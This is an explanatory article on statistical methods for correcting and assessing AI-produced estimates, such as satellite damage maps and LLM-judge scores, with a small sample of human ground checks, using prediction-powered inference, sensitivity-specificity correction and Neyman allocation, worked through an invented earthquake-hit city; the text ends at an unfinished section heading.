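# Using a small number of costly ground checks to correct and oversee large-scale AI assessments

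## What it means to check AI estimates against the ground

After an earthquake, flood or storm, relief agencies need to know which buildings across a whole city are still standing. Software can now estimate this from satellite images within hours, but people can confirm only a small part of the results on site. Ground checking means sending people to verify some of the software's estimates, then using what they find to correct the others or to decide how far to rely on them. The methods come partly from survey statistics and partly from map-making, where specialists have long had to measure the errors of maps too large to verify in full.

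An AI situational assessment is a set of estimates, one for every item in an area or caseload, that an AI system produces faster than people could verify them. An item is any unit that someone could assess on its own, such as a building, a map cell or a written claim. The AI estimate is the value the system assigns to an item, such as "destroyed" or "not destroyed", and a flagged item is one with a positive estimate. A check is a costly human verification of one item. Many writers call the result of a check "ground truth". *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) avoids the phrase because people also apply it to readings of sharper satellite images and because even field surveys contain errors. For a first calculation, it is simplest to assume that checks are always right.

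*HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind, a web platform from Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab. An analyst marks some buildings or patches of ground in a post-disaster image, a small model learns from those marks, and the model then scores every building outline in the scene. The platform and its forerunners have supported responses to 31 disasters since early 2023. After the August 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, on Maui, satellite images became available at 9 a.m., and by 1 p.m. the lab had delivered a map showing 1,700 damaged buildings. Robinson and colleagues call such maps "prioritization aids" and warn against using them in place of field validation. Images from above do not show a collapsed interior under an intact roof, for example.

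The same arrangement is used outside disaster response. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) describe firms that use language models to score customer feedback and simulate survey answers, then pay people to label a small share of the material. Ecologists estimate deforestation from satellite images, and astronomers estimate what fraction of galaxies are spirals. Kher, Oikonomou and Zampetakis (2025) use both as test cases in *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference*. They observe that the number of human-labelled items typically limits precision in such work, while predictions and computing time cost little by comparison.

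Ground checks are scarce because inspectors have to travel, often over blocked roads and among buildings that an aftershock could bring down, and few people are trained to judge a cracked column. Even expert reading of satellite images, which involves no travel or danger, is slow, costly and hard to scale when several disasters coincide, according to Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*. Time is also short, since decisions about rescue and shelter have to be made in the first hours. If each inspector checks ten buildings a day, a team of ten can complete 500 checks in five days but would need 1,000 days to visit 100,000 buildings.

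### An invented city

Suppose an earthquake destroys 5,000 of a city's 100,000 buildings. An AI system examines satellite images of every building. It correctly flags 3,000 of the destroyed buildings (60%) and misses the other 2,000. It also wrongly flags 2,850 of the other 95,000 buildings (3%). The relief agency receives a map with 5,850 flagged buildings and has money to check 500 buildings on the ground. It knows how many buildings the city has and how many were flagged, but not how many were destroyed, missed or wrongly flagged.

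The error rates are invented but plausible. Robinson and colleagues report an outside evaluation that compared a Microsoft damage map, made after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, with the actual state of health facilities. The map correctly flagged 43% of the damaged facilities and wrongly flagged 6% of the undamaged ones.

An omission error is a real case that the AI misses, and a commission error is a case the AI reports that is not real. The rates calculated from these errors have different names in mapping, medicine and machine learning.

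| Rate | Related terms | In the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| Omission error rate | 100% minus recall, sensitivity or producer's accuracy | 2,000 of 5,000 destroyed buildings (40%) |
| Commission error rate | 100% minus precision or user's accuracy | 2,850 of 5,850 flagged buildings (49%) |
| False-alarm rate | 100% minus specificity | 2,850 of 95,000 buildings not destroyed (3%) |
| Overall accuracy | share of all items with a correct estimate | 95,150 of 100,000 buildings (95%) |

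The commission error rate and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse, and both are calculated from the same 2,850 wrongly flagged buildings. Even a 3% false-alarm rate, applied to 95,000 buildings, produces nearly as many wrong flags as right ones.

Overall accuracy is even less useful here. A map that showed no destruction anywhere would be right about 95% of the buildings in this city, almost the same score as the AI's. The same problem occurs in real data. Cioppa and colleagues note that a model that always answered "no damage" would reach 75% accuracy on xBD, the standard collection of labelled disaster images. *Accuracy and Area Estimation* (Olofsson, 2025) gives the example of a region that has lost 2% of its forest, where a map of unbroken forest is 98% accurate but useless.

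The raw count of 5,850, however, is only 17% above the true 5,000, which is close enough for an official who wants only a rough total for a funding appeal. It is close because the 2,850 wrong flags more than offset the 2,000 missed buildings. The true total always equals the flagged items, plus the missed ones, minus the wrongly flagged ones, so here it is 5,850 + 2,000 − 2,850 = 5,000. The two kinds of error can cancel completely, but Olofsson calls this "highly unlikely" and says that nobody may assume it. Even complete cancellation would correct only the total. Two fifths of the destroyed buildings would still be missing from the map, and a crew sent to a flagged address would find a destroyed building not much more than half the time.

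### Bias, variance and the standard error

An estimate can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is the average error over many repetitions of the procedure, and variance is how much the estimates differ from one repetition to the next.

The raw AI count is biased. In the invented city it is 850 too high, and in a city ten times as large, with the same share destroyed and the same error rates, it would be 8,500 too high. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2019) shows that the bias, as a share of all items, does not depend on the number of items. This is why specialists in land-cover maps no longer measure an area by adding up map cells. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from Earth-observation data, points out that when omissions and commissions are unequal, averaging over more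 cells does not remove the error but only "fixes it in place".

Now suppose the agency ignores the AI and spends its 500 checks on buildings drawn by lot. It should find about 25 destroyed ones. Each checked building stands for 200 in the city, so 25 finds give an estimate of 5,000. An unlucky draw might contain 20 destroyed buildings, for an estimate of 4,000, or 31, for an estimate of 6,200. Over all possible draws the estimates average out at exactly 5,000, which is what statisticians mean by an unbiased method. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that comes from sampling by chance. It is the square root of the variance, and for this sample it is

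√(0.05 × 0.95 / 500) × 100,000 ≈ 975 buildings.

So the raw count, with its error of 850, is a little closer to the truth than a typical estimate from 500 random checks. The agency cannot know this, because the size of the AI's bias depends on numbers the agency doesn't have. But it can calculate the standard error from the sample itself and reduce it by doing more checks (four times as many checks halve it). Most methods for using checks well combine the two approaches by starting from the AI count and correcting it with errors measured on a sample.

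All of this depends on how the agency picks the buildings to check. In a probability sample, items are drawn by chance, and each has a known, non-zero probability of being checked. The probabilities may differ between items, as long as the agency allows for this in the calculation. If inspectors visit only buildings beside passable roads, they do not produce a probability sample, because buildings on blocked streets have no chance of a visit. If rubble blocks the streets with the most collapses, the inspectors' estimate will be too low, and more visits of the same kind will not correct it.

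### Three jobs for a check

People send out inspectors for different purposes, and 500 checks that serve one purpose well may serve another badly.

One use of ground checks is to correct a total, such as the number of destroyed buildings in the city, which determines how much shelter to stock and how much money to request. The standard error above suggests that a few hundred checks placed at random across the whole city can do this tolerably well.

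Correcting a local estimate is harder. A district officer wants the number for one district or street, and accuracy varies from place to place. Tyukavina and colleagues list cloud cover, the satellite's viewing angle and the landscape among the causes. If the invented city has 50 equal districts, 500 random checks leave ten for each, and those ten will find an average of 0.5 destroyed buildings. A citywide surplus of 850 flags could combine large surpluses in some districts with large shortfalls in others, and ten checks per district would be unlikely to reveal this. Tyukavina and colleagues therefore recommend a separate accuracy assessment for any sub-region that matters, with extra checks there if needed. The same problem can arise with groups of people or questions. Kher and colleagues mention medical imaging models that perform well overall but poorly on rare subgroups of patients. In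 a survey that Ye and colleagues studied, for 38% of the questions, adding a language model's answers made the human results no more precise.

Checks can also help someone decide whether to act on an AI estimate, or whether to trust the AI at all. A crew may want confirmation of one flagged building before it brings in heavy equipment. An agency may want to know whether the map is good enough to guide aid across a whole district. What counts as good enough depends on the use. A search team can tolerate false alarms if the AI misses few collapsed buildings, while an office that pays compensation may care more about avoiding false alarms. Cioppa and colleagues insist that only the eventual user of a method should set such requirements.

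The jobs compete for the same inspectors. If all 500 checks go to flagged buildings, the inspectors will confirm about 256 destroyed ones, ten times as many as they would find in a random sample of the whole city. But they will learn nothing about the 2,000 destroyed buildings among the 94,150 that the AI did not flag, so the agency cannot correct the total.

### The same AI in another disaster

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of items that are really positive. It is one obstacle to measuring an AI's error rates once and reusing them, which would save an agency a lot of work. Suppose the same AI is used in other cities of 100,000 buildings, where it still detects 60% of destroyed buildings and wrongly flags 3% of the rest.

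| Buildings destroyed | Buildings flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Missed | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 3,570 | 600 | 2,970 | 400 | 83% |
| 5,000 (5%) | 5,850 | 3,000 | 2,850 | 2,000 | 49% |
| 7,000 (7%) | 6,990 | 4,200 | 2,790 | 2,800 | 40% |
| 40,000 (40%) | 25,800 | 24,000 | 1,800 | 16,000 | 7% |

When the earthquake has destroyed 1% of the buildings, the raw count is more than three and a half times the true number, and when it has destroyed 40%, the count is more than a third too low. An agency that found the count 17% too high in the invented city, and so subtracted 17% in the next one, would barely reduce the first error and would worsen the second. Precision does not carry over either, since the share of flags that are wrong falls from 83% in the first case to 7% in the second, even though the AI is the same.

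The raw count is right at only one prevalence, which Meertens and colleagues show is q/(p + q), where p is the share of real cases that the AI misses and q is the share of other items that it wrongly flags. For this AI, that is 0.03/(0.40 + 0.03), or about 7%. A much more accurate classifier has the same problem. In their example, an algorithm searches the websites of 100,000 companies for webshops, missing 1% of the webshops and wrongly flagging 0.5% of the other companies. If there are 10,000 real webshops, the expected count is 10,350, which is 3.5% too high. If there are 1,000, the same calculation gives 1,485, which is nearly 50% too high.

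The share of buildings damaged varies widely between disasters. After Hurricane Melissa in 2025, Robinson and colleagues estimated that 62% of the larger buildings they could assess around Black River, Jamaica, had damage. After the 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela, their map flagged 12% of the cloud-free buildings on the coast as damaged.

The table also assumes, generously, that the AI's error rates stay constant. In Jamaica they varied even within one storm. Robinson and colleagues report 96% recall and 82% precision in Black River, and 76% recall and 91% precision in the parish of St. Elizabeth, where they used aerial instead of satellite images. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of the raw count to the true count, so the raw count was about 17% too high in Black River and about 16% too low in St. Elizabeth. Analysts produced these figures by looking at the images again, without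 field visits, so the figures may leave out damage that no image shows.

Those models were trained on labels from the scene they assessed. Models trained only on earlier disasters do worse. Cioppa and colleagues cite tests on BRIGHT, a collection of images from 14 disasters, in which the average score for overlap between predicted and actual damage fell from around 50% to below 40% when the models had no labelled examples from the new event. They conclude that nobody can yet predict how a method will perform on a new dataset. An agency therefore has to check buildings in its own city to learn the AI's error rates there.

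## Correcting a total with a random sample of checks

If the agency in the invented city picks its 500 buildings at random, giving every building the same chance, it can use them to measure how far off the map is and then adjust the count.

The agency starts with the number of flags in the whole city, 5,850. It then scores each check by comparing the map with what the inspectors found: +1 for a wrong flag, −1 for a missed building and 0 for a correct estimate. Suppose the inspectors find 14 wrong flags and ten missed buildings, about what an average sample would contain. The net error is 4 in 500 checks, or 0.8%, which corresponds to 800 buildings in the city. The agency therefore reports 5,850 − 800 = 5,050 destroyed buildings.

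Written generally, with Y for the truth about an item and f for the AI estimate, the method is

corrected average = (average of f over all items) − (average of f − Y over the checked items).

Multiplying by the number of items gives the total. The formula works for quantities such as repair costs as well as for yes-or-no answers.

The corrected total is unbiased because the average error in a random sample is, over many draws, the same as the average error in the whole city. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives the proof in one line: the expected value of f plus the expected value of Y − f is the expected value of Y. The proof does not require f to be accurate. If an AI flags all 100,000 buildings and inspectors find 475 of the 500 they check still standing, then 95% of the checked flags are wrong. The correction subtracts 95,000, leaving an estimate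 of 5,000, the same as the agency would have calculated from the checks alone.

The proof requires that the checked items represent the rest. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) list this among the method's core assumptions, along with the assumption that the model wasn't trained on the checked items. They consider both largely untestable from the data, so an agency has to ensure they hold by how it draws its sample.

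### Why full correction can make things worse

An unbiased estimate may still be imprecise. With n random checks in a city of N buildings, the standard error of the corrected total is

N × √(variance of (f − Y) / n).

In the invented city the AI is wrong about 4,850 buildings, and the variance of its errors is 0.0485 − 0.0085² ≈ 0.0484. With 500 checks, the corrected total has a standard error of 984 buildings. Using the checks alone gives 975, so the agency would have done slightly better without the AI's map. AI errors are about as common as destroyed buildings (4,850 against 5,000), so measuring the errors is no easier than measuring the destruction. If the AI had placed its 5,850 flags at random, the corrected total would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be 1,432.

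The formula leaves out two small terms. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) explains that when the AI has assessed every item in a fixed population, the variance is multiplied by 1 − n/N, because the true values of the checked items are known. Here that lowers the standard error from 984 to 982. When the AI has assessed only a sample of the items, the average of f is also uncertain, so the variance of f divided by the size of that sample has to be added.

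### The tuning weight

The remedy is to rely on the AI only in part. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduce a tuning weight, λ, for this purpose:

estimate = (average of Y over the checked items) + λ × (average of f over all items − average of f over the checked items).

A weight of 0 ignores the AI, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction above, with its terms rearranged. The bracket shows whether the draw included too few or too many flagged buildings. Take again the unlucky draw with only 20 destroyed buildings and an estimate of 4,000 from the checks alone. Suppose the map had flagged 11 of those 20 and nine standing buildings in the sample. Then 4% of the sample is flagged, compared with 5.85% of the city, a shortfall equivalent to 1,850 buildings across the city. A draw with too few flagged buildings probably has too few destroyed ones as well. Full correction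 adds all 1,850 and gives 5,850, which is too many because about half of the flags are wrong. A weight of 0.49 adds 907 and gives 4,907.

The best weight follows from the variance of the estimated average,

[variance of Y − 2λ × covariance of Y and f + λ² × variance of f] / n.

This is a parabola in λ, and its lowest point is at

λ = covariance of Y and f / variance of f.

At the best weight, the variance is the variance of Y, divided by n, times (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the truth and the AI estimate. When the AI covers a very large population, tuning therefore cuts the variance by a fraction ρ² compared with using the checks alone. In the invented city, the covariance is 0.03 − 0.05 × 0.0585 ≈ 0.0271 and the variance of f is 0.0585 × 0.9415 ≈ 0.0551, so the best weight is 0.49. The squared correlation is 0.28, and the standard error is 975 × √0.72 ≈ 827 buildings. Without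 the AI, the agency would need 500/0.72 ≈ 695 random checks for the same precision. The extra 195 checks would take ten inspectors about two days.

For yes-or-no estimates, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the weight is the share of flagged items that are real cases minus the share of unflagged items that are, here 51.3% − 2.1%. The agency can calculate both shares from its own checks. In the unlucky draw they are 11 of 20 and 9 of 480. Applying these shares to the 5,850 flagged and 94,150 unflagged buildings gives about 4,983 real cases, which is the tuned estimate with the weight taken from that draw. Chen, Lu and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, no standard method can get a more precise estimate from the same flags and random checks.

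The parabola also shows why full correction fails. Any weight between zero and twice the best weight is better than ignoring the AI, so a weight of 1 helps only if the best weight is above one half. In the invented city, the best weight is just below one half. The parabola is flat near its lowest point, and any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 keeps the standard error below 860, so a rough estimate of the best weight is good enough.

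The claim by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic that their intervals "always improve" on those from labelled data alone is a large-sample result. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a narrower exact guarantee, that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight. Calculating the weight from the same checks adds a small bias that shrinks as the number of checks grows. Song and colleagues also report a 2025 finding by Mani and colleagues that, for normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation, ignoring its sign, exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checks. The threshold is 0.045 with 500 checks, far below the invented AI's correlation of 0.53, but it rises to 0.58 with five checks, so using the same AI would then make the estimate worse.

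How much the AI helps also depends on how common the damage is. The table uses the same AI as before, with 60% sensitivity and a 3% false-alarm rate, and 500 random checks in each city.

| Buildings destroyed | Standard error, checks alone | Full correction | Best weight | Standard error at best weight | Equivalent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 445 | 813 | 0.16 | 424 | 552 |
| 5,000 (5%) | 975 | 984 | 0.49 | 827 | 695 |
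| 40,000 (40%) | 2,191 | 1,777 | 0.71 | 1,687 | 844 |

Where destruction is rare, most of the AI's flags are wrong and full correction nearly doubles the standard error. With a more accurate AI, one with 90% sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the standard error in the city with 5% destruction would fall to 431, and the 500 checks would give an estimate as precise as about 2,560 checks without the AI.

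The tuned standard error of 827 is only slightly smaller than the raw count's actual error of 850, but the agency can calculate the standard error from its own checks.

### An old method under a new name

In 1938 the statistician Jerzy Neyman described double sampling, now usually called two-phase sampling, in which a surveyor takes a cheap measurement on a large sample and a costly one on part of that sample. Survey statisticians later developed ways to use cheap data on a whole population without assuming the data were accurate. Mozer traces the full correction to the "difference estimator" that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, and the tuned version to the generalized regression estimator, which sets the weight to the slope from regressing the true values on the predictions.

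*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) brought the approach to machine learning and named it prediction-powered inference, or PPI. The paper calls the measured error the "rectifier". Later that year, PPI++ added the tuning weight and faster algorithms.

Mozer shows that the old and new formulas for an average are identical, and says that the PPI literature has not fully acknowledged this. The criticism only partly applies to the first PPI paper, in which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues call their estimator of an average the difference estimator. It applies more to the PPI++ paper, which says that survey methods are limited to simple quantities and do not use machine learning. Mozer points out that a survey statistician's prediction model may well be a random forest, a common machine-learning method.

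In *Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data*, Gronsbell, Gao and colleagues (2026) find earlier uses of the same method in economics and computer simulation. The economics example is a 1962 method for estimating several related regressions together. In computer simulation, researchers studying a new statistical test can also run a familiar test on the same simulated data. Because they know how often the familiar test should succeed, they can correct the new test's result for chance variation in the simulated data. The best weight for this correction is again a covariance divided by a variance.

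With PPI, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues added a single recipe that covers medians and other quantiles, regression coefficients and any other quantity that minimizes a convex loss function. The user doesn't need to know how the AI works. Mozer accepts both features as new, and also credits PPI with better software and with making the weight an explicit choice. Gronsbell and colleagues have since adapted a two-phase sampling method from 2000 to AI predictions. In large samples, their version never does worse than using the checked data alone, even for regression coefficients.

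For an agency that wants only a total, the criticism is largely right. This is good news for the agency, because survey statisticians have studied the formula for fifty years and know how to divide checks between groups and look for groups in which the errors differ. By September 2026, the equivalence was familiar enough that *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) states it in a sentence before turning to a harder case, in which the same sample also trains the model.

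### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

Epidemiologists have long used a different correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The share of positive results is

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ),

where θ is the true share of cases. Solving for θ gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

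In the invented city this is (0.0585 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0285/0.57 = 0.05, or 5,000 buildings. The answer is exact because the example uses the true error rates, which an agency would have to measure.

If it does so with 500 random checks, the total has a standard error of about 1,560 buildings, compared with 975 for the checks alone and 827 for the tuned correction. The sample contains only about 25 destroyed buildings, so the measured sensitivity has a standard error of ten percentage points. Specificity is measured on 475 buildings and is known to within about 0.8 points, but even this small error matters because it applies to 95% of the city. The formula then divides both errors by 0.57, which makes them larger.

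Chen, Lu and colleagues recently compared the two routes for AI judges, which are language models that grade the answers of other models while people grade a small share. They prove that when the human-graded items are a random sample, even untuned PPI is more precise in large samples than the sensitivity and specificity formula, unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations with judges that were right 60% of the time, the formula's confidence intervals (the ranges meant to contain the truth with a stated probability) were roughly ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI.

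They also tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair, and the methods used human votes for a random tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with tuned PPI, 0.35 to 0.44 with full correction and 0.76 to 0.96 with the formula. An interval 0.96 wide covers nearly every possible win rate. By the ordinary textbook formula, those 41 to 49 human votes alone should give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so judges this weak probably saved no human work.

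Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, still recommend the sensitivity and specificity formula, and derive a condition under which it is more precise than human grading alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the condition requires both to be at least about 85%. At 90%, it also requires that between 17% and 83% of the answers be correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. Damage after most disasters is too rare for the formula to meet this condition.

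### Error rates from another population

Another reason Lee and colleagues prefer the formula is that the checks may come from a different population. Developers often collect human grades once and reuse them for new batches with a different share of correct answers. An agency would do the same if it applied the checks from one earthquake to the next. The table shows what would happen if it applied the exact results from the invented city to two other cities, assuming the AI's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

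| True number destroyed | Flags | Estimate with borrowed average error | Estimate with borrowed tuned correction | Estimate with borrowed sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,570 | 2,720 | 3,879 | 1,000 |
| 40,000 | 25,800 | 24,950 | 14,807 | 40,000 |

PPI fails here because the AI's average error depends on how many buildings the earthquake destroyed. The tuned correction does even worse because it pulls the estimate towards the old city's 5,000 destroyed buildings. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that held the true share of correct answers at 50% while varying the share in the human-graded set from 25% to 75%. Only the formula based on sensitivity and specificity stayed unbiased.

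The advantage depends entirely on stable error rates. That is a fair assumption for a judge that runs with the same model and instructions, although Lee and colleagues note that a judge's verdicts may also depend on an answer's length or style. The assumption is much weaker for damage maps, as the gap in recall between two parts of Jamaica showed. Suppose the AI's false-alarm rate in a new city is 4% rather than the borrowed 3%, and 5,000 buildings are again destroyed. The map then has 6,800 flags, from which the formula estimates 6,667 destroyed buildings. The difference of one percentage point raises the estimate by 1,667, which is twice the standard error of a tuned estimate from 500 local checks, and the mistake could not be detected from the flags alone.

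So an agency that can draw a random sample in its own city should use the tuned correction. It should use borrowed sensitivity and specificity only in the first hours, before any inspector has gone out.

Borrowing can also happen inside one city. Mozer warns against using a single pooled correction to compare two groups. Suppose half of the city's buildings are old masonry, where the AI's count is 950 too low, and half are concrete, where it is 1,800 too high. The citywide count is still 850 too high. A pooled correction subtracts 425 from each half, which leaves masonry 1,375 too low and concrete 1,375 too high. The citywide total is now right, but the difference between the halves is wrong by 2,750, and more checks would not reduce that error. To compare the halves, the agency has to measure a separate correction for each.

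### How many checks are enough

Before sending anyone out, an agency may want to know how many checks its question requires. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide formulas for this. Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. When the AI covers far more items than people check, the number of checks needed is about

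n = (variance of Y) × (1 − ρ²) / S².

S is the largest standard error the question allows. For a test with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, S is the difference to be detected divided by 2.80. An agency that only wants a certain precision can use its target standard error, as a share of all items, for S.

Suppose the aid plan for the invented city assumes 3,000 destroyed buildings, and the agency wants an 80% chance of detecting that this figure is too low if the true number is 5,000. The difference is 2% of all buildings, so S is 0.02/2.80 ≈ 0.0071. Without the AI map, the agency needs 0.0475/S² ≈ 933 checks. With the map, the number falls by the squared correlation, 28%, to about 671. The full formula, which allows for the limited number of buildings, gives 673. Both requirements exceed the budget. With 500 checks, the chance of detecting that the figure is too low is 68% with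 the map and 54% without it.

For a yes-or-no question, the formula needs three inputs: the share of real cases, the sensitivity and the specificity. Nobody knows their values before the first check. Chen, Guo and Li estimated these inputs from a pilot set of labelled items, then tested the resulting plans on held-out data. The table gives their results for 80% power.

| What the study measures | Items with predictions only | Squared correlation | Labels needed without AI | Labels needed with AI |
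|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of two pancreatic cell types, weak model | 500 | 0.14 | 785 | 740 |
| Mix of two pancreatic cell types, best model | 500 | 0.98 | 785 | 306 |
| Average blood pressure | 2,000 | 0.22–0.26 | 187 | 142–149 |
| Share of skin images showing melanoma | 10,000 | below 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296–1,310 |

The melanoma models ranked images by risk fairly well. The best scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, and for such a rare outcome even a useful model saved fewer than 40 labels out of 1,334. Good published accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many inspections an AI will save.

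Having too few predictions also limits how far the number of labels can be cut. In the pancreas example, a squared correlation of 0.98 should cut the labels needed from 785 to about 16, but the plan needs 306 because there are predictions for only 500 further cells, which leaves the average prediction itself too uncertain. A relief agency whose map covers every building does not have this problem. In simulations with 50 labels, the benefit of more predictions levelled off once there were 10 to 20 predictions per label.

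Chen, Guo and Li found the formulas least reliable with fewer than about 25 checks, and with small samples of very skewed quantities. With 20 checks and a highly accurate AI, the formulas overstated statistical power by about 10%. Repair costs are likely to be skewed, since a few buildings can account for much of the total, so an agency planning a cost survey should allow for more checks than the formulas suggest.

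## Choosing which items to check

So far the agency has chosen its 500 buildings at random from the whole city. On average, such a sample would contain 29 flagged buildings and 471 unflagged ones, the same proportions as on the map. The agency can get a more precise total from the same 500 visits by using the map to decide which buildings to inspect.

### Neyman allocation

In stratified sampling, surveyors divide the items into groups (strata) and draw a separate random sample from each. The obvious strata here are the 5,850 flagged buildings and the 94,150 unflagged ones. As in the tuned correction, the agency multiplies the share of checked buildings found destroyed in each stratum by the number of buildings there, then adds the two results. The way the agency divides its checks between the strata affects the standard error of this total but doesn't bias it, as long as both strata get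 some checks.

The variance of the total is the sum, over the strata, of

(N × S)² / n,

where N is the number of items in the stratum, n is the number of checks there and S is the standard deviation of the true values. For a yes-or-no question, S is √(p(1 − p)), with p the share of real cases. It is 0.50 for the flagged buildings, about half of which are destroyed, and 0.14 for the unflagged ones, of which 2.1% are destroyed.

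One more check in a stratum lowers the variance by about (N × S)²/n². If this gain is larger in one stratum than in the other, the agency can lower the total variance by moving a check there. No move helps once the gain is the same in both, which happens when n is proportional to N × S. This rule is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934.

In the invented city, N × S is about 2,924 for the flagged buildings and 13,576 for the unflagged ones. The flagged buildings therefore get 500 × 2,924/16,500 ≈ 89 checks, and the unflagged ones get 411. The standard error is 16,500/√500 ≈ 738 buildings, compared with 827 for the tuned correction. Without the AI, the agency would need about 872 random checks for the same precision.

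Four fifths of the checks go to unflagged buildings, which look intact from above, because there are 16 times as many of them as flagged buildings. Even with 411 checks, they account for 82% of the variance in the estimated total. A flagged building is still three and a half times as likely to be checked as an unflagged one (1.5% against 0.44%), because its true state is much harder to guess.

Checking more flagged buildings cannot remove that doubt, because even visiting all 5,850 would give the same result whether the AI had missed 2,000 other buildings or 20,000.

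| Checks of flagged buildings | Checks of unflagged buildings | Missed buildings found, on average | Standard error of the total | Standard error of the share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 (proportional) | 471 | 10.0 | 828 | 9.3 points |
| 89 (Neyman) | 411 | 8.7 | 738 | 5.3 points |
| 250 (equal) | 250 | 5.3 | 878 | 3.2 points |
| 450 | 50 | 1.1 | 1,925 | 2.4 points |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | no valid estimate | 2.2 points |

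Neyman allocation requires values of S, which are unknown before the first check, but a rough guess is enough. Inspecting anywhere from 50 to 150 flagged buildings keeps the standard error below 765. If the agency wrongly guessed that 70% of the flags were right and that the AI had missed 1% of the other buildings, it would inspect 111 flagged buildings, and the standard error would be 742.

When AI estimates vary within a stratum, as with repair costs, the division of checks among strata should depend on how much the AI's errors vary in each. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) derives a Neyman-type rule for doing this when people label a small part of a dataset and a model labels the rest. The rule gives more human labels to strata where the model's errors vary more. In the paper's simulations, stratifying consistently improved precision when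 the errors had a pattern, such as a bias in one group or a wider spread in another.

### Strata in land-cover mapping

Specialists who check deforestation maps face the same choice, since the mapped change usually covers a small part of the land. Olofsson, Foody and colleagues recommend stratified random sampling, with the map's classes as strata, in *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (2013; journal version 2014). They advise starting with checks in proportion to each class's area, then moving some to the rarer classes, but stopping before every class has the same number. Equal numbers give good estimates of a rare class's commission errors (land wrongly mapped as that class), but worse estimates of omission errors (land wrongly left out of a class) and of areas.

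*Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling* (2012) similarly warns that extra checks of mapped change help to measure commission errors but do not necessarily help to estimate the area of change. The guide to AREA2, a software tool for such estimates, recommends allocating checks roughly in proportion to class size, with enough in the small classes. Neyman allocation in the invented city fits this advice, giving the flagged buildings 18% of the checks although they are 6% of the buildings.

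The strata are fixed once inspectors have started. Olofsson and colleagues explain that if the AI produces a better map halfway through, the agency can still use its checks to assess the new map, but it has to keep the weights from the strata it used to draw the sample.

Inspectors would also rather check ten buildings in one street than ten scattered across the city, because such clusters save travel. But neighbouring buildings resemble each other, so each extra check in a street adds less information. If r is the correlation between buildings in the same street and inspectors check m buildings per street, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as with the same number of scattered checks. With ten buildings per street and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 500 clustered checks are worth about 179 scattered ones. Olofsson and colleagues cite a study of land cover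 in Europe in which a square of 10 by 10 kilometres gave no more information than about 25 random points. They recommend clusters only where the savings are substantial or the question requires them.

The hardest problem in this field is the omission error in a very large stratum. Each unflagged building that inspectors check under Neyman allocation represents 229 others, so finding one more or one fewer missed building changes the estimated total by 229. The effect can be much greater for forests, because intact forest may cover nearly the whole country. Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates*, warn that such errors can leave a country unable to show that deforestation has fallen, and it can then lose payments that depend on this evidence.

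The usual remedy is to separate the places where omissions are likely from the rest. Olofsson notes that missed forest loss typically occurs close to mapped loss, so analysts draw a buffer around the mapped loss and treat it as a separate stratum. Suppose that in the invented city 10,000 unflagged buildings are next to flagged ones, and that these include 1,600 of the 2,000 missed buildings. Neyman allocation then assigns 118 of the 500 checks to the flagged buildings, 148 to the buffer and 234 to the other 84,150 buildings. The standard error falls from 738 to 554. Matching that without the AI would take 1,550 random checks.

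A wrong guess about the buffer reduces precision without adding bias. If the missed buildings were spread evenly over all unflagged buildings, the same 118, 148 and 234 checks would give a standard error of 846, slightly larger than that of the tuned correction from a plain random sample.

### A checking probability for every building

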